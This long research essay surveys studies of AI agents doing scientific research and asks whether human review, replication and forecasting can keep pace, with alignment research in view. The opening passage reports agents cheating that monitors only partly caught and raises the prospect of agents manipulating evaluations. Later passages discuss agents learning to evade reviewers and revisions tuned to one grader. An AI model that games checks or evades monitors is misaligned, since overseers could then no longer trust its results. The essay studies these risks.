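Only one of these methods reached the top three for its failure, and none became a reported result. The 2.4% covers only the cheating that the monitors found. The second review could correct false alarms but not recover anything the first monitor had missed. To estimate the true rate, researchers would have to plant known cases in the logs and count how many the monitor caught. Chen and colleagues add that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined agent might manipulate the evaluation itself.

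### Open-ended research questions

Both of Anthropic's experiments gave the agents a number to improve. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents without one. The questions came from two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. An agent tried to answer each paper's central question without seeing the paper, and the researchers who wrote the paper then reviewed the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

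One question was whether researchers can separate a language model's personality into traits and control them by changing its weights. The other was how to detect when a model that analyses tables of data has become less accurate because the data have changed. The agents used Claude Opus 4.8, the model in Chen and colleagues' main experiment. They had six days, $3,000 for model use and further credits for running experiments.

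The reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, but not because of the engineering. The agents surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments without help, although most of the project's collaborators had expected them to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The agents' first hypotheses also resembled those the human authors had started with.

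The agents failed at deciding what to do with the results. They dropped promising hypotheses after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data, and then wrote papers about why the remaining ideas didn't work. One had planned to explore for about 42 hours but settled on a method after five. Both left more than half of their model-use budget unspent.

Over about fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own AI review system never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. But it listed the serious faults alongside minor ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats or narrowing their claims. More checking of this kind would not have helped much, because the agents did not fix the problems it had already found.

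Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, and saw similar failures. Still, two research questions are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Some members of the core team are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement will happen soon, which they disclose as a possible bias. Newer models might do better, and the team plans to test several. The experiment is good evidence that success on scored problems does not guarantee success on open-ended ones, but it is weak evidence about how long this difference will last.

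### Checking with and without a score

In Chen and colleagues' experiment, checking kept up with output on the scored problems because the researchers had automated most of the checking. Each benchmark had to run in about 30 minutes, roughly as long as the training. People did most of their work in advance. They chose the benchmarks and inspected about 25 examples and 25 model answers from each, which would have taken the same effort for 1,500 methods as for 15. This supports the optimistic view that validation can speed up along with research, as long as the benchmarks remain a good measure of what researchers care about.

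Only ten of the 1,601 methods, one for each failure, went through the more demanding checks, which were the main tests on larger models and in audits. That was enough for a search for one good method, because the researchers could ignore the others, but it would not be enough if later work relied on all the results, including the many reports that something had failed.

Kirgis and colleagues studied only two open-ended questions because each needed reviewers who knew the subject in depth and could spend days on a paper. AI reviewers were far quicker and correctly rejected both papers, but a reviewer that rejects everything would have done the same. Testing whether AI reviewers can recognise good research would require including good papers.

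Replication would not have solved the problem either. In the project on tabular data, the agent tried several signals from inside the model, found that none of them worked well enough, and concluded that no such signal could. The expert reviewer agreed from experience that those signals don't work, but called the general conclusion "a huge leap". A second team could have reproduced every measurement without correcting the faulty inference.

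An expert could easily see that mistake, but Bowkis and colleagues worry about mistakes that are harder to see. If developers train agents to produce research that reviewers approve, the agents will learn to avoid the mistakes reviewers notice, and the remaining mistakes will tend to be ones reviewers miss. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable AI reviewer could drive rapid progress by providing this kind of training signal. If the reviewer is only fairly reliable, the same training could make the rejection rate fall faster than the error rate.

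## Field reports and surveys of AI output that outran review

The researchers who ran those experiments decided in advance how to check the results. People who set agents to work without such a plan can end up with more research than they have time to read. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) describe how this happened to them at Purdue University. Mathematicians and machine-learning researchers have reported similar cases, and some counted how many results people checked.

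### A few weeks of production, months of review

Gusev and Bernal Neira ran ordinary coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, on a single machine. They gave the agents a topic or a whole field and access to papers and software, and told them to keep making progress, but supplied no scientific ideas. Each result had to pass a review by a new agent with no memory of the work.

Within a few weeks, the agents had produced material for 45 potential papers in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science. Of these, 22 were complete drafts, nine shared a summary document and 14 existed only as notes. The agents also proposed eight programmes of laboratory experiments in catalysis, which nobody has carried out. The researchers paid $800 a month for subscriptions, and estimate that the first four weeks would have cost more than $15,000 at pay-per-use prices. The agents could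 have produced more, because they spent most of the time waiting for usage limits to reset. On the first day of one run, they wrote more notes than the researchers could read in a week.

To estimate the review time, Gusev and Bernal Neira assumed that a person would need three working days to check each item for correctness, novelty and usefulness:

(45 + 8) × 3 = 159 working days

They round this to 160 days, or more than seven months of full-time work for one person. This is an estimate, since nobody timed a review, and the researchers think three days is short for a careful check of a paper-length draft. The drafts and summary documents alone run to 1,699 pages, so the reviewer would have to read about 11 pages a day. The total would be 53 days at one day per item and 530 at ten.

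Even the lowest of these figures is well above the 20 working days in a four-week month. At three days per item, about eight people working full-time could have kept up if they knew the fields. At $150 an hour, the rate for a researcher in Chen and colleagues' experiment, their 159 eight-hour days would have cost about $190,000, far more than the agents did.

Nobody yet knows how much of the material is sound. Gusev and Bernal Neira found no major scientific error in the part they checked, but they don't claim that this holds for the rest. The agents had already caught serious errors, including faulty checks behind a benchmark claim, which they then withdrew. Nobody can say how many errors they missed without an independent human review of the same material. Some results have proofs in Lean, a program that checks every logical step, but the researchers have not yet confirmed that the proved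 statements match the claims in the drafts.

A seven-month wait is not unusual in science. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a 2013 study that found average delays of 9 to 18 months between submission and publication, depending on the field. The greater difficulty is that their agents were still running, and at the same pace, four more weeks of output would add another 160 days of review.

### How many results people checked in other cases

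Thomas Bloom keeps a database of hundreds of unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that Feng and colleagues screened 700 of these problems with Google's Gemini, and that Zheng and colleagues built a system that collected about 6,500 candidate problems from 51,000 papers. *ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system that takes a problem from a machine-learning paper, tries to beat the published method and writes a new paper about the result.

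| Case | Results produced | Results people checked | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gusev and Bernal Neira | 45 potential papers, 8 experimental programmes | A part | No major error found so far |
| Feng and colleagues, Erdős problems | 212 candidate solutions | 200 | 63 correct, 13 meaningful |
| Zheng and colleagues, problems from papers | 77 selected results | 15 | One later turned out to be already known |
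| Nam and colleagues, machine learning | 86 papers | 33 | Rated level with accepted papers on average |

Feng and colleagues' screening is the most informative about error rates, because experts graded almost every candidate. Fewer than a third were correct, and only 13 were meaningful. A correct proof can still be worth little if, for instance, it exploits careless wording that makes the problem trivial. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) divides the 13 into five apparently new solutions and eight already published solutions that the system located. The experts therefore graded 40 candidates for each apparently new solution. As the same paper points out, 13 out of 700 problems is not a success rate, because the 13 combine solving problems with searching the literature. Nobody had independently confirmed that all 700 problems were still open, either.

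Searching the literature takes expertise of its own. In January 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs of several Erdős problems, and another AI system translated them into Lean. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) notes that some of these problems already had published solutions. Problem 397 was a question from China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Lean can't detect earlier solutions because it checks only whether a proof is valid.

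Newer models probably produce a larger share of correct proofs than the model Feng and colleagues used in early 2026. Experts would then waste less time on incorrect proofs, but would still have to judge whether each correct one was new and worth having.

Zheng and colleagues let an automated grader choose their 77 results and obtained expert review for about one in five. *Bolzano* (2026) describes a similar system but uses a stricter standard for problems from papers at STOC, a theoretical computer science conference. It reports only four results from that collection. Its developers checked all four carefully, and the source papers' authors verified them. People who posed a problem are well placed to recognise a solution, but they too will run out of time if many systems start sending them proofs.

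### The reviewers of ScientistTwo

Nam and colleagues gave ScientistTwo 107 problems from papers accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences. By their own measurements, it beat the published method on 86 of them. In the 33 cases whose costs they analysed, a paper took two and a half days and cost $3,765 on average.

Nine human reviewers read 33 papers by ScientistTwo, all based on problems from NeurIPS, and rated their overall quality 3.7 out of 5. They judged the papers comparable to the accepted human papers, with slightly less sound methods but a stronger range of experiments. Kirgis and colleagues' reviewers had rejected both papers that agents wrote with the same coding model, Claude Opus 4.8. But ScientistTwo had an easier task, since each problem came with datasets and a score to beat. Its developers also organised the evaluation.

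A good rating means that a paper looks ready to publish, which is weaker evidence than a successful replication. Even in human work, reviewers found only a quarter to a third of the errors or weaknesses that researchers had planted in a manuscript, according to controlled trials cited by Gusev and Bernal Neira.

An automated audit looked for faults that are hard to see in the text of a paper. It reran the code and reproduced the reported scores for all 49 papers in the final set. An earlier version of the system had produced 50 papers, and in 11 of them the description of the method did not match the code, which a reviewer could not have known from the paper alone. Nam and colleagues then added agents to correct such mismatches, after which every paper passed. That perfect score is less informative than the original failures because the corrections targeted the same faults that the audit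 measured.

ScientistTwo also revised its papers in response to an AI reviewer called ScholarPeer. Nam and colleagues had a second AI reviewer, which played no part in the revisions, judge the same papers. The counts below follow from the acceptance rates they report for 49 papers:

| Stage | Accepted by ScholarPeer | Accepted by the second reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | 23 | 24 |
| After one round of revision | 39 | 36 |
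| After two rounds | 46 | 34 |

The first round seems to have improved the papers by both reviewers' standards, but the second did so only by the standards of ScholarPeer, the reviewer the system was revising for. The other reviewer's drop of two papers out of 49 could easily be chance, so the second round may have done no harm. Still, anyone who looked only at ScholarPeer's reviews would have believed the papers were still getting better.

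Checking also cost much less relative to production than in the Purdue case. Three days of a reviewer's time at $150 an hour cost $3,600, almost the same as producing one of ScientistTwo's papers. For Gusev and Bernal Neira's agents, which needed little computing for their theoretical work, production cost less than a tenth as much as review would. Expensive experiments therefore limit output to some extent, though a company with a large computing budget can run many at once.

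### OpenAI's mathematical results

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that about ten thousand agents had proved in 88 hours that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can break down. These equations describe how fluids such as water and air flow. In a breakdown, or singularity, some quantity becomes infinite and the equations stop describing the flow. The proof covers three-dimensional flow driven by a smooth outside force. Writing it in Lean and checking it took another 17 hours.

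Independent review has been much slower. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million-dollar prize for resolving whether such breakdowns can occur. On 11 September, it said the problem "has apparently been settled", but described its evaluation as deliberately unhurried. When Gusev and Bernal Neira completed their account in late September, mathematicians had not finished reviewing the 166-page report. Part of their task was to confirm that the Lean statement matches the mathematical claim. Two papers building on the construction had already appeared, but both took it as given, so they are not evidence that the proof is right and would lose much of their value if it were wrong.

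Confirmation came faster for a result that Anthropic reported in August. The Riemann hypothesis is that certain points of a function, called its nontrivial zeros, all lie on one line. A version of Claude proved that more than 66% of them do, up from the previous best of about 42%. Mathematicians read and condensed the argument, and within weeks an independent proof by a different method reached the same bound, which is about as close as mathematics comes to a replication. The speed is encouraging, but the problem is famous, so specialists had strong reason to drop other work for it.

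Few results are likely to get this much attention. In September, OpenAI said that the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof had resolved more than 100 other open problems and that an advisory group of mathematicians would help coordinate their release. OpenAI had not yet published these results when Gusev and Bernal Neira finished writing, so independent reviewers could not check them.

At three working days each, 100 results would occupy one reviewer for 300 working days, or more than a year. Results with Lean proofs could take less time, because reviewers can concentrate on whether the formal statement is the right one and whether the result is new. Review could also take much longer. Mathematicians were still reviewing the Navier–Stokes proof more than two weeks after its announcement, even though it had been checked in Lean. Mathematics probably has enough specialists to review 100 such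 results once, if they are willing to set aside their own research, but finding them every month would be much harder.

### How much of the saved time goes into checking

These are all unusual projects. Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and the United Kingdom to see how AI affects ordinary scientific work. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that 46% of the scientists whose work AI speeds up spend over a quarter of the time they save checking its output. The survey also found a growing backlog of untested hypotheses.

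The 46% figure is consistent with AI saving scientists time overall. A scientist who saves ten hours a week and spends three of them on checking still gains seven. The survey data are self-reported, and two of the three organisations behind the survey belong to a company that sells AI. The survey also does not show how many errors the checking caught. This matters because a scientist who approves a wrong result after a ten-minute glance saves more time than one who spends a day finding the error.

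Some software teams now have people review only the changes the team considers risky and leave the rest to tests and AI reviewers, according to Gusev and Bernal Neira. A laboratory could review alignment research in the same way, but it would need to be good at recognising risk, because human reviewers would miss a serious fault in work that looked routine.

### How far these cases apply to alignment

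None of these cases shows how often agents produce work faster than reviewers can check it. Researchers are more likely to write about a run that overwhelmed them with results than about one that produced nothing useful. They also favour well-known problems. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) lists 50 claims by people who used AI on open mathematical problems, and 14 explicitly concern questions posed by Erdős. The paper presents the list as a sample of claims, not a count of problems solved.

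None of the cases comes from alignment research either, and most come from fields where machines can do more of the checking. Mathematicians can use Lean, and ScientistTwo had a numerical score for every problem. Alignment researchers have comparable scores for crisp tasks, such as reducing a model's sycophancy on a fixed benchmark, so ScientistTwo is a reasonable comparison for those. They have no such score for whether a benchmark measures the right thing, so I expect people to need more time for questions like that than these cases suggest.

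Reviewers also need access to the evidence. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 automated research systems, most of them built for AI research. Developers had released the code for 83% of the systems, but only 38% came with the random seeds or execution logs needed to reproduce a run. Only 38% came with any account of how the developers had checked whether results were new. An AI company can avoid much of this problem internally by keeping complete logs, as Chen and colleagues did, but outside reviewers would depend on what the company chose to release.

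Alignment has few potential reviewers. Transformer's estimate implies that about 600 full-time researchers were thinking seriously about catastrophic AI risk in 2025. If all of them stopped their own work and reviewed one item every three working days, they could check 1,000 a week. Gusev and Bernal Neira's agents produced about 13 a week, if we count the work as four weeks. About 75 such groups of agents could therefore keep the whole field busy reviewing, for roughly $1.1 million every four weeks at pay-per-use prices. The calculation assumes that alignment results take as long to produce and check as results in optimisation theory, which nobody has measured. But a large AI company could afford the cost even if this estimate were ten times too low.

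## Replication by people and by agents

Checking research by reading it takes specialists' time, and alignment has only a few hundred specialists. Replication could take much less of their time if agents wrote the code and ran the experiments. Whether replication can then keep up with automated researchers depends on which kind of test the agents run and how often a test fails for reasons unrelated to the claim.

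### Three grades of test

Rerunning the saved code is the easiest test, but it checks only the reported numbers. If the results clearly differ, either the agent misstated the numbers or the saved code did not produce them. A match rules out few other errors, because the rerun repeats any bug in the code.

In a reimplementation, someone writes new code from the paper's description, usually keeping the original data and model. A bug or an unreported setting is unlikely to carry over to the new code, so the reimplementation can refute the claim that the described method caused the improvement.

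A test under new conditions changes something that shouldn't matter if the claim is general, such as the model or, in the invented sycophancy example, the style of pressure the user applies. Only this kind of test can refute the claim that the method works beyond the original experiment. A company relies on that claim when it moves a method from a small model to its public assistant.

Failures are harder to interpret at the higher grades, because the replicator has to make more choices and may simply have guessed wrong. *ИИ может найти нужные данные в научной статье, выполнить расчёты* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, describes an astronomy experiment in which researchers defined 12 ways of analysing one dataset before running any of them. The results ranged from 2.16 to 3.53 kiloparsecs (a unit of astronomical distance), and only one analysis matched the published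 figure of about 2.70. The original paper stated the correction needed to get that figure, but the AI agents did not recognise its importance until the calculations showed its effect. The researchers also found ambiguities in 11 of the 13 *Nature* papers they examined.

### Replication by people

The Open Science Collaboration spent almost four years repeating 100 psychology studies for *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (2015). Camerer and colleagues repeated 18 laboratory experiments in economics (2016). In machine learning, Raff (2019) tried to reproduce 255 papers without using the original code and succeeded with 162, as Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) note in *RECLAIM*. DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded the most recent large programme, SCORE, to assess the social and behavioural sciences.

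| Programme | Attempted | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology (2015) | 100 studies | 36% |
| Experimental economics (2016) | 18 studies | 61% |
| Machine learning (2019) | 255 papers | 63.5% |
| SCORE (2026) | 164 papers | 49.3% |

These rates are not directly comparable. Raff counted reimplementations that worked, while the headline figures for the other three programmes count statistically significant results in the same direction as the original.

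SCORE sampled 3,900 papers and used three kinds of test. The Population Association of America's *Collection of Papers Reporting SCORE Outcomes* (2026) lists these as the same data with the same analysis, the same data with a different analysis, and new data with the same analysis. The success rate in the table is for new data and comes from *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), which also reports that 151 of 274 individual claims replicated (55.1%).

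Whether a paper counts as replicated depends heavily on the definition of success. When the SCORE researchers applied 13 criteria, the share of papers that replicated ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%. The median correlation also fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. Some decline was likely, because the researchers had chosen only positive results to replicate. If an alignment method cut sycophancy by 25 percentage points in the original experiment and by 10 in the replication, the replication would count as a success by the usual criterion, but a safety assessment that assumed a 25-point reduction would be too optimistic.

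SCORE was also slow. DARPA was seeking proposals in March 2019 (Social Science Space, 2019). *Nature* received the replication paper in March 2025 and published it 13 months later. The whole programme involved 865 researchers (Center for Open Science, *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility*, 2026). Yet of 1,500 papers eligible for replication, teams started on 198 and finished 164, partly because they needed people with the right expertise, equipment and interest. They tested 274 claims in about six years, or fewer than one a week. The agents in the worked example would produce that many claims in four weeks, even at their starting rate of 10 a day.

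### Reruns by agents

Agents have become very good at rerunning code that is known to work. In CORE-Bench, a benchmark released in 2024, an agent gets the code and data behind a published paper and must reproduce particular results. The best agent scored 21% on the hardest version in 2024, and a late-2025 model scored 78%. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that by June 2026 the best agent had scored 100% on a corrected version and the next four had scored 97.4%. Corrections were needed because strong agents had exposed 15 faulty tasks and 20 with shortcuts.

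Agents also save people time. In a small randomised experiment, five of the researchers each tried to reproduce results from a selection of 20 papers, sometimes with an agent and sometimes without. Working with an agent cut the time by more than half. The true saving was probably larger, because a fifth of the sessions without an agent reached the three-hour limit unfinished. However, somebody still has to decide which reruns to recheck, and the agents' confidence could not guide that choice because it did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. In the reliability tests, agents passed 93% of the time but gave an average confidence of 32%.

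Most published papers are much harder to rerun than the ones in CORE-Bench, which includes only code that somebody has confirmed to work. In July 2026, the research-review company SAI released an audit of the 168 papers chosen for talks at the ICML conference. According to 机器之心's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), SAI's system downloaded the code, models and data, ran the experiments and compared the results with the text. It completed 105 reproductions, of which only 34 confirmed more than 40% of a paper's claims and eight confirmed more than 80%. *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题* (程, 2026) also gives the counts of 34 and eight, but out of 92 papers with at least five checkable claims. SAI has a commercial interest in showing that ordinary peer review misses problems, so independent confirmation would be useful.

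Many of the failures came from missing files and broken software, which do not show that a result is false. But the audit also found more serious mismatches. One paper's selling point was that its method trained only 0.77% of a model's parameters, but in the released model 6.31% were trained. Four papers depended on models that are no longer available, so nobody can rerun them.

An agent can find some of these faults without repeating the experiments. Iversen, Nasri and colleagues tested this in *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*. Their system audited 100 papers, retrieved code for 87, and reported 609 discrepancies between those 87 papers and their code. Eleven researchers judged a sample of 120 findings and called only 1.7% incorrect, but this does not measure how many faults the system missed. The system could locate the code that produced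 all the results it traced for only 8% of the papers.

An AI company can avoid most of these problems because it controls how its agents store their work. If it keeps descriptions that match the code, as Chen and colleagues did, and also saves the data, software environment and models, its rerun rate should be closer to that on CORE-Bench than to that in SAI's audit.

### Reimplementation by agents

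Reimplementation is much harder. In PaperBench, a benchmark from early 2025, agents had to replicate machine-learning papers without the original code. On a subset of three papers, doctoral-level researchers earned 41% of the available credit after 48 hours, and the best agent earned 27%. At the $150 an hour in Chen and colleagues' experiment, 48 hours of human work would cost $7,200.

Salunkhe and colleagues provide a more recent measurement. They chose 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025 and fixed one central result for each, along with a tolerance and a computing budget. Four agents attempted every paper once, and a separate AI model graded the evidence they left behind. The best agent for each level of difficulty did as follows:

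| What the agent received besides the paper | Papers reproduced by the best agent |
|---|---|
| Code, data and trained model | 41% |
| Code and data, so it had to train the model | 27% |
| Data but no code | 15% |

Failed attempts used an average of 29% of their computing budget, so computing power was not the main obstacle. Even on the papers with the largest budgets, the agents used only 6.2% of what they were allowed and reproduced one result in 48 attempts. Their most common mistake was to write the whole method without checking any part of it against numbers in the paper. In another 76 of the 400 attempts, the agent ran the right experiment but got a result outside the tolerance. No person attempted the same papers on the same machines, so nobody knows how many of those misses were due to the agent, chance or errors in the papers.

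The experiment probably understates what the strongest agents could do in late 2026, because Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini to save money. A better procedure can also improve agents' replications. In *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*, Hans and Bilionis (2026) turned each selected claim into a target and accepted a replication as finished only when the agent's files contained the evidence. In twelve runs on four papers, the agent matched all 158 targets. But the summary *Replicating ML Papers with Agents* notes that repeated runs divided the same paper into different targets and differed in how closely they matched its numbers. Four papers are also too few to show that the procedure would work across a field.

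Results in physics are mixed. On PRBench, a 2026 benchmark, no agent reproduced a physics paper from start to finish. Another agent worked through 111 computational-physics papers and raised substantive concerns about roughly two fifths of them. Finding a possible fault may be easier than reproducing an entire paper, but each concern still has to be investigated.

### What a failed replication is worth

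When agents often fail to replicate true claims, a failed replication is only weak evidence that a claim is false. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 claims are false, and that an agent confirms 40% of the true claims and 5% of the false ones. It confirms 280 true claims and 15 false ones, so a confirmed claim is 95% likely to be true, and a laboratory could rely on it. Among the 705 claims the agent fails to confirm, about 40% are false, which is not much higher than the 30% among all the claims.

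More attempts would help if their errors were independent. After three attempts per claim, the agents would confirm 78% of the true claims and 14% of the false ones, and about 63% of the claims that failed all three attempts would be false. But agents built on the same model may make correlated errors, in which case the second and third attempts would add less than this.

In a large public trial in summer 2026, different teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and the paper-discussion site AlphaXiv had invited people to reproduce ICML papers with coding agents. The rules, in Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026*, required participants to make an independent attempt when a paper had no code and to label scaled-down experiments as "toy". In 19 days, 1,221 participants examined 2,226 papers. Abid reports in *What We Learned by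 Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that an automated judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers, and that the agents fully reproduced 266, or 12%.

The disagreements were not always mistakes by the judge. A commenter on a forum post by ProCreations, the runner-up, describes two agents that tested the same mathematical claim about a range of values. One found a counterexample at the end of the range, while the other tested mainly values inside it and counted the claim as verified. Both reports could be accurate, but only the first agent ran the decisive test, and a laboratory that recorded the majority verdict might discard it.

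### The computing cost

Rerunning every method from Chen and colleagues' experiment would be cheap. The 1,601 methods trained for about 30 minutes each on one graphics processor:

1,601 × 0.5 = about 800 GPU-hours

Three training runs with different random seeds would show how much of each score was luck, and would take about 2,400 GPU-hours. This would cost about $4,800 at the $2 per hour that Salunkhe and colleagues assume for an H100, a processor widely used in AI research. A hundred H100s could finish the training in a day.

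These figures leave out evaluation, which could take longer than the training. If each method needed four benchmarks of 30 minutes each, evaluating the three runs would add about 9,600 GPU-hours. The total would be 12,000 GPU-hours, or $24,000, still a small expense for an AI company.

Having agents reimplement the methods would cost somewhat more. Salunkhe and colleagues spent an average of $12.21 per attempt, including computing, so one attempt at each of the 1,601 methods would cost about $20,000. They spent $66 for each successful reproduction, but this average doesn't reflect the difficulty of the expensive papers, where only one attempt succeeded. Chen and colleagues' methods may be easier to reimplement than conference papers because their descriptions were reviewed.

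The costs are very different when a claim depends on training a large model from scratch. Suppose that a frontier-scale run occupies 50,000 processors for 90 days. These are assumed figures, but they illustrate the scale:

50,000 × 24 × 90 = 108 million GPU-hours

At $2 an hour, one replication would cost $216 million and use 45,000 times as much computing as training all 1,601 small methods three times. Running it with three seeds would cost almost $650 million. A company would rarely spend that much to check one claim, such as one about how removing certain documents from the training data affects a model's honesty.

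Replication can get expensive well below that scale. 机器之心 gives a median cost of about $8,900 for fully reproducing one of the ICML papers, and more than $100,000 for 17 of them. But many alignment methods apply only at the end of training, so a company could avoid most of the cost of testing them by starting from a saved copy of the large model. It would still need to use the large model, because Wen and colleagues found that a method that works on a small model may not help on a large one.

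### What limits replication

Reruns can keep pace with automated researchers when the claims are precise and concern small models. A rerun needs roughly as much computing power as the original training and evaluation, and it doesn't require a search for ideas. If output doubles, a company can keep up by doubling the hardware it uses for reruns, so the limit is how much of its computing power it is willing to use for checking. Running every method three more times would take three times as much computing power as producing the original results, so a company might prefer to rerun only the most important methods.

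Agents' lack of skill is currently the main limit on reimplementation, and people have to make up for it. In the ICML trial, agents falsified or contested at least one claim in 23% of the papers, or about 510. If an expert needed two hours per paper to resolve these disputes, 19 days of work by agents and their users would create about six months of full-time work for one person. Skipping this step would be risky, because later review overturned some of the falsifications. The trial also found real errors, which several authors confirmed and began to correct.

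Better agents should reduce the number of false alarms. Agents' scores on CORE-Bench rose from 21% to 100% in less than two years, and reimplementation may improve as quickly, at least for papers that describe their methods fully. Experts would then spend most of their time deciding whether a new condition is a fair test of the claim, as in the disagreement over the mathematical range. That judgement is less clear-cut than running the test, and adding more agents does not increase the number of people who can make it.

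Elapsed time is the limit on replicating claims about large models and long periods of use. More processors can shorten a training run only up to a point. A replication that begins after a three-month run ends may take another three months, and the company may have replaced the model by then.

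## Studies of predicting research results before testing

Replicating a three-month training run may take too long to be useful, but forecasting the result takes only minutes. Social scientists have tried forecasting for the same reason. *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (2025) collected judgements on 100 claims from the pandemic, when governments had to set policy before anyone could replicate the research behind it. A laboratory could use forecasts while it waited for tests, if it knew how far to trust them.

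### Grading a forecast

Over several questions, the Brier score is the average of the squared differences between forecast and outcome. In this invented example, a forecaster has judged whether four claims will replicate:

| Forecast | Outcome | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | Replicated (1) | 0.04 |
| 60% | Failed (0) | 0.36 |
| 30% | Failed (0) | 0.09 |
| 90% | Replicated (1) | 0.01 |

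The average is 0.125. A forecaster who knows nothing about the claims can always score 0.25 by answering 50%, so the Center for Open Science uses 0.25 as a baseline.

Under this rule, exaggerating one's confidence worsens the expected score. Someone who believes that a claim has a 70% chance of replicating expects a score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21 by answering 70%, and a worse score of 0.30 by answering 100%.

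A forecaster can be right on average without being able to tell which claims will replicate. *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (2026) gives the example of a forecaster who answers 30% every time when 30% of claims replicate. That forecaster would score 0.21 and beat the baseline, but would not help a laboratory choose which claims to trust.

### People, markets and automated forecasts

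In a replication market, researchers trade contracts that pay one token if a finding replicates and nothing if it doesn't. The closing price is roughly the group's estimate of the probability that the finding will replicate. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled data from four projects that ran these markets, covering 103 findings from psychology, economics and other social sciences. Counting a price of at least half a token as a prediction of replication, the markets correctly predicted the results for 75 findings (73%). Surveys of the same people correctly predicted 68 (66%), a difference that could be due to chance. Predicting that every finding would fail to replicate would have been correct for 53.

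Market predictions of failure were more reliable than predictions of success. Of the 31 findings predicted to fail, 28 did, but only 47 of the 72 predicted to replicate did so. Traders were too optimistic: the average price implied a 63% chance of replication, but only 49% of the findings replicated. A laboratory with similar forecasters could give low priority to claims they expected to fail, but it would still have to test the rest.

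People did about as well in SCORE, a large replication programme in the social sciences. The Center for Open Science reports that human forecasts collected in two ways were 76% and 78% accurate, each by its most favourable measure. Three automated methods were not consistently effective.

Automated forecasts have since improved, though unevenly. In the first round of a public competition that the Center for Open Science launched in 2025, none of the ten teams beat the 0.25 baseline on 132 claims. In the second round, all 15 teams beat it on 130 claims. About 78% of the claims in their top-rated fifth replicated, compared with 33% in the bottom fifth. In the third round, only eight of 15 teams beat the baseline. Its 41 claims came from health research instead of SCORE, and a smaller share of them replicated than in the earlier rounds the teams had learned from. With so few claims, chance may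 also have affected the result. Alignment forecasters could face similar shifts whenever a new model changes how often claims hold up.

### Predicting AI experiments

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could predict which of two ideas, such as two jailbreaking methods, would do better on a set of benchmarks. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs of ideas and their results from conference papers, and let it search earlier papers. Without the training, none of the models they tried did better than guessing.

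| Test | Forecaster | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1,585 published pairs | Trained system | 77% |
| 45 of these pairs, on language processing | Trained system | 64.4% |
| The same 45 pairs | Majority of five experts | 48.9% |
| The same 45 pairs | Best expert on each topic | 60.0% |
| 33 unpublished pairs | Trained system | 63.6% |

The system's lead over the experts may be due to chance. It got 29 of the 45 pairs right and the expert majority got 22. If the two were equally good and their answers independent, a gap at least this large would occur about 13% of the time. The unpublished ideas are the fairest test, because the system could not have seen the results in its training data. It got 21 of those 33 pairs right, but random guessing would do at least as well about 8% of the time.

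Success at predicting results in other sciences may not carry over to alignment research. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024), models beat experts and were more often right when they were confident. Wen and colleagues point out that the models only had to tell a real abstract from a copy with altered results, which even a small model can do more than 80% of the time.

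By late 2026, the best general models could make useful predictions about small experiments without special training. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had AI models propose changes to programs for eight machine-learning tasks, ran the changes, and asked five models to predict the new scores. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 correctly predicted whether the score would improve or worsen for 82% of 269 ideas, and the weakest model did so for 69%. However, the researchers had asked for half of the ideas to make the score worse, which may have made the direction easier to guess than in ordinary research. Opus 5.5's predictions accounted for 49% of the variation in results overall, but for 94% on one task and 39% on another.

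Some prediction error is unavoidable because the same experiment gives slightly different results each time. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) estimated this minimum error by repeating 24 experiments nine times each, then had models predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. Models have closed about half the gap between this minimum and the error of the simplest forecast, which is that the next score will equal the last one. If the trend continues, they will close 90% of the gap by about October 2030.

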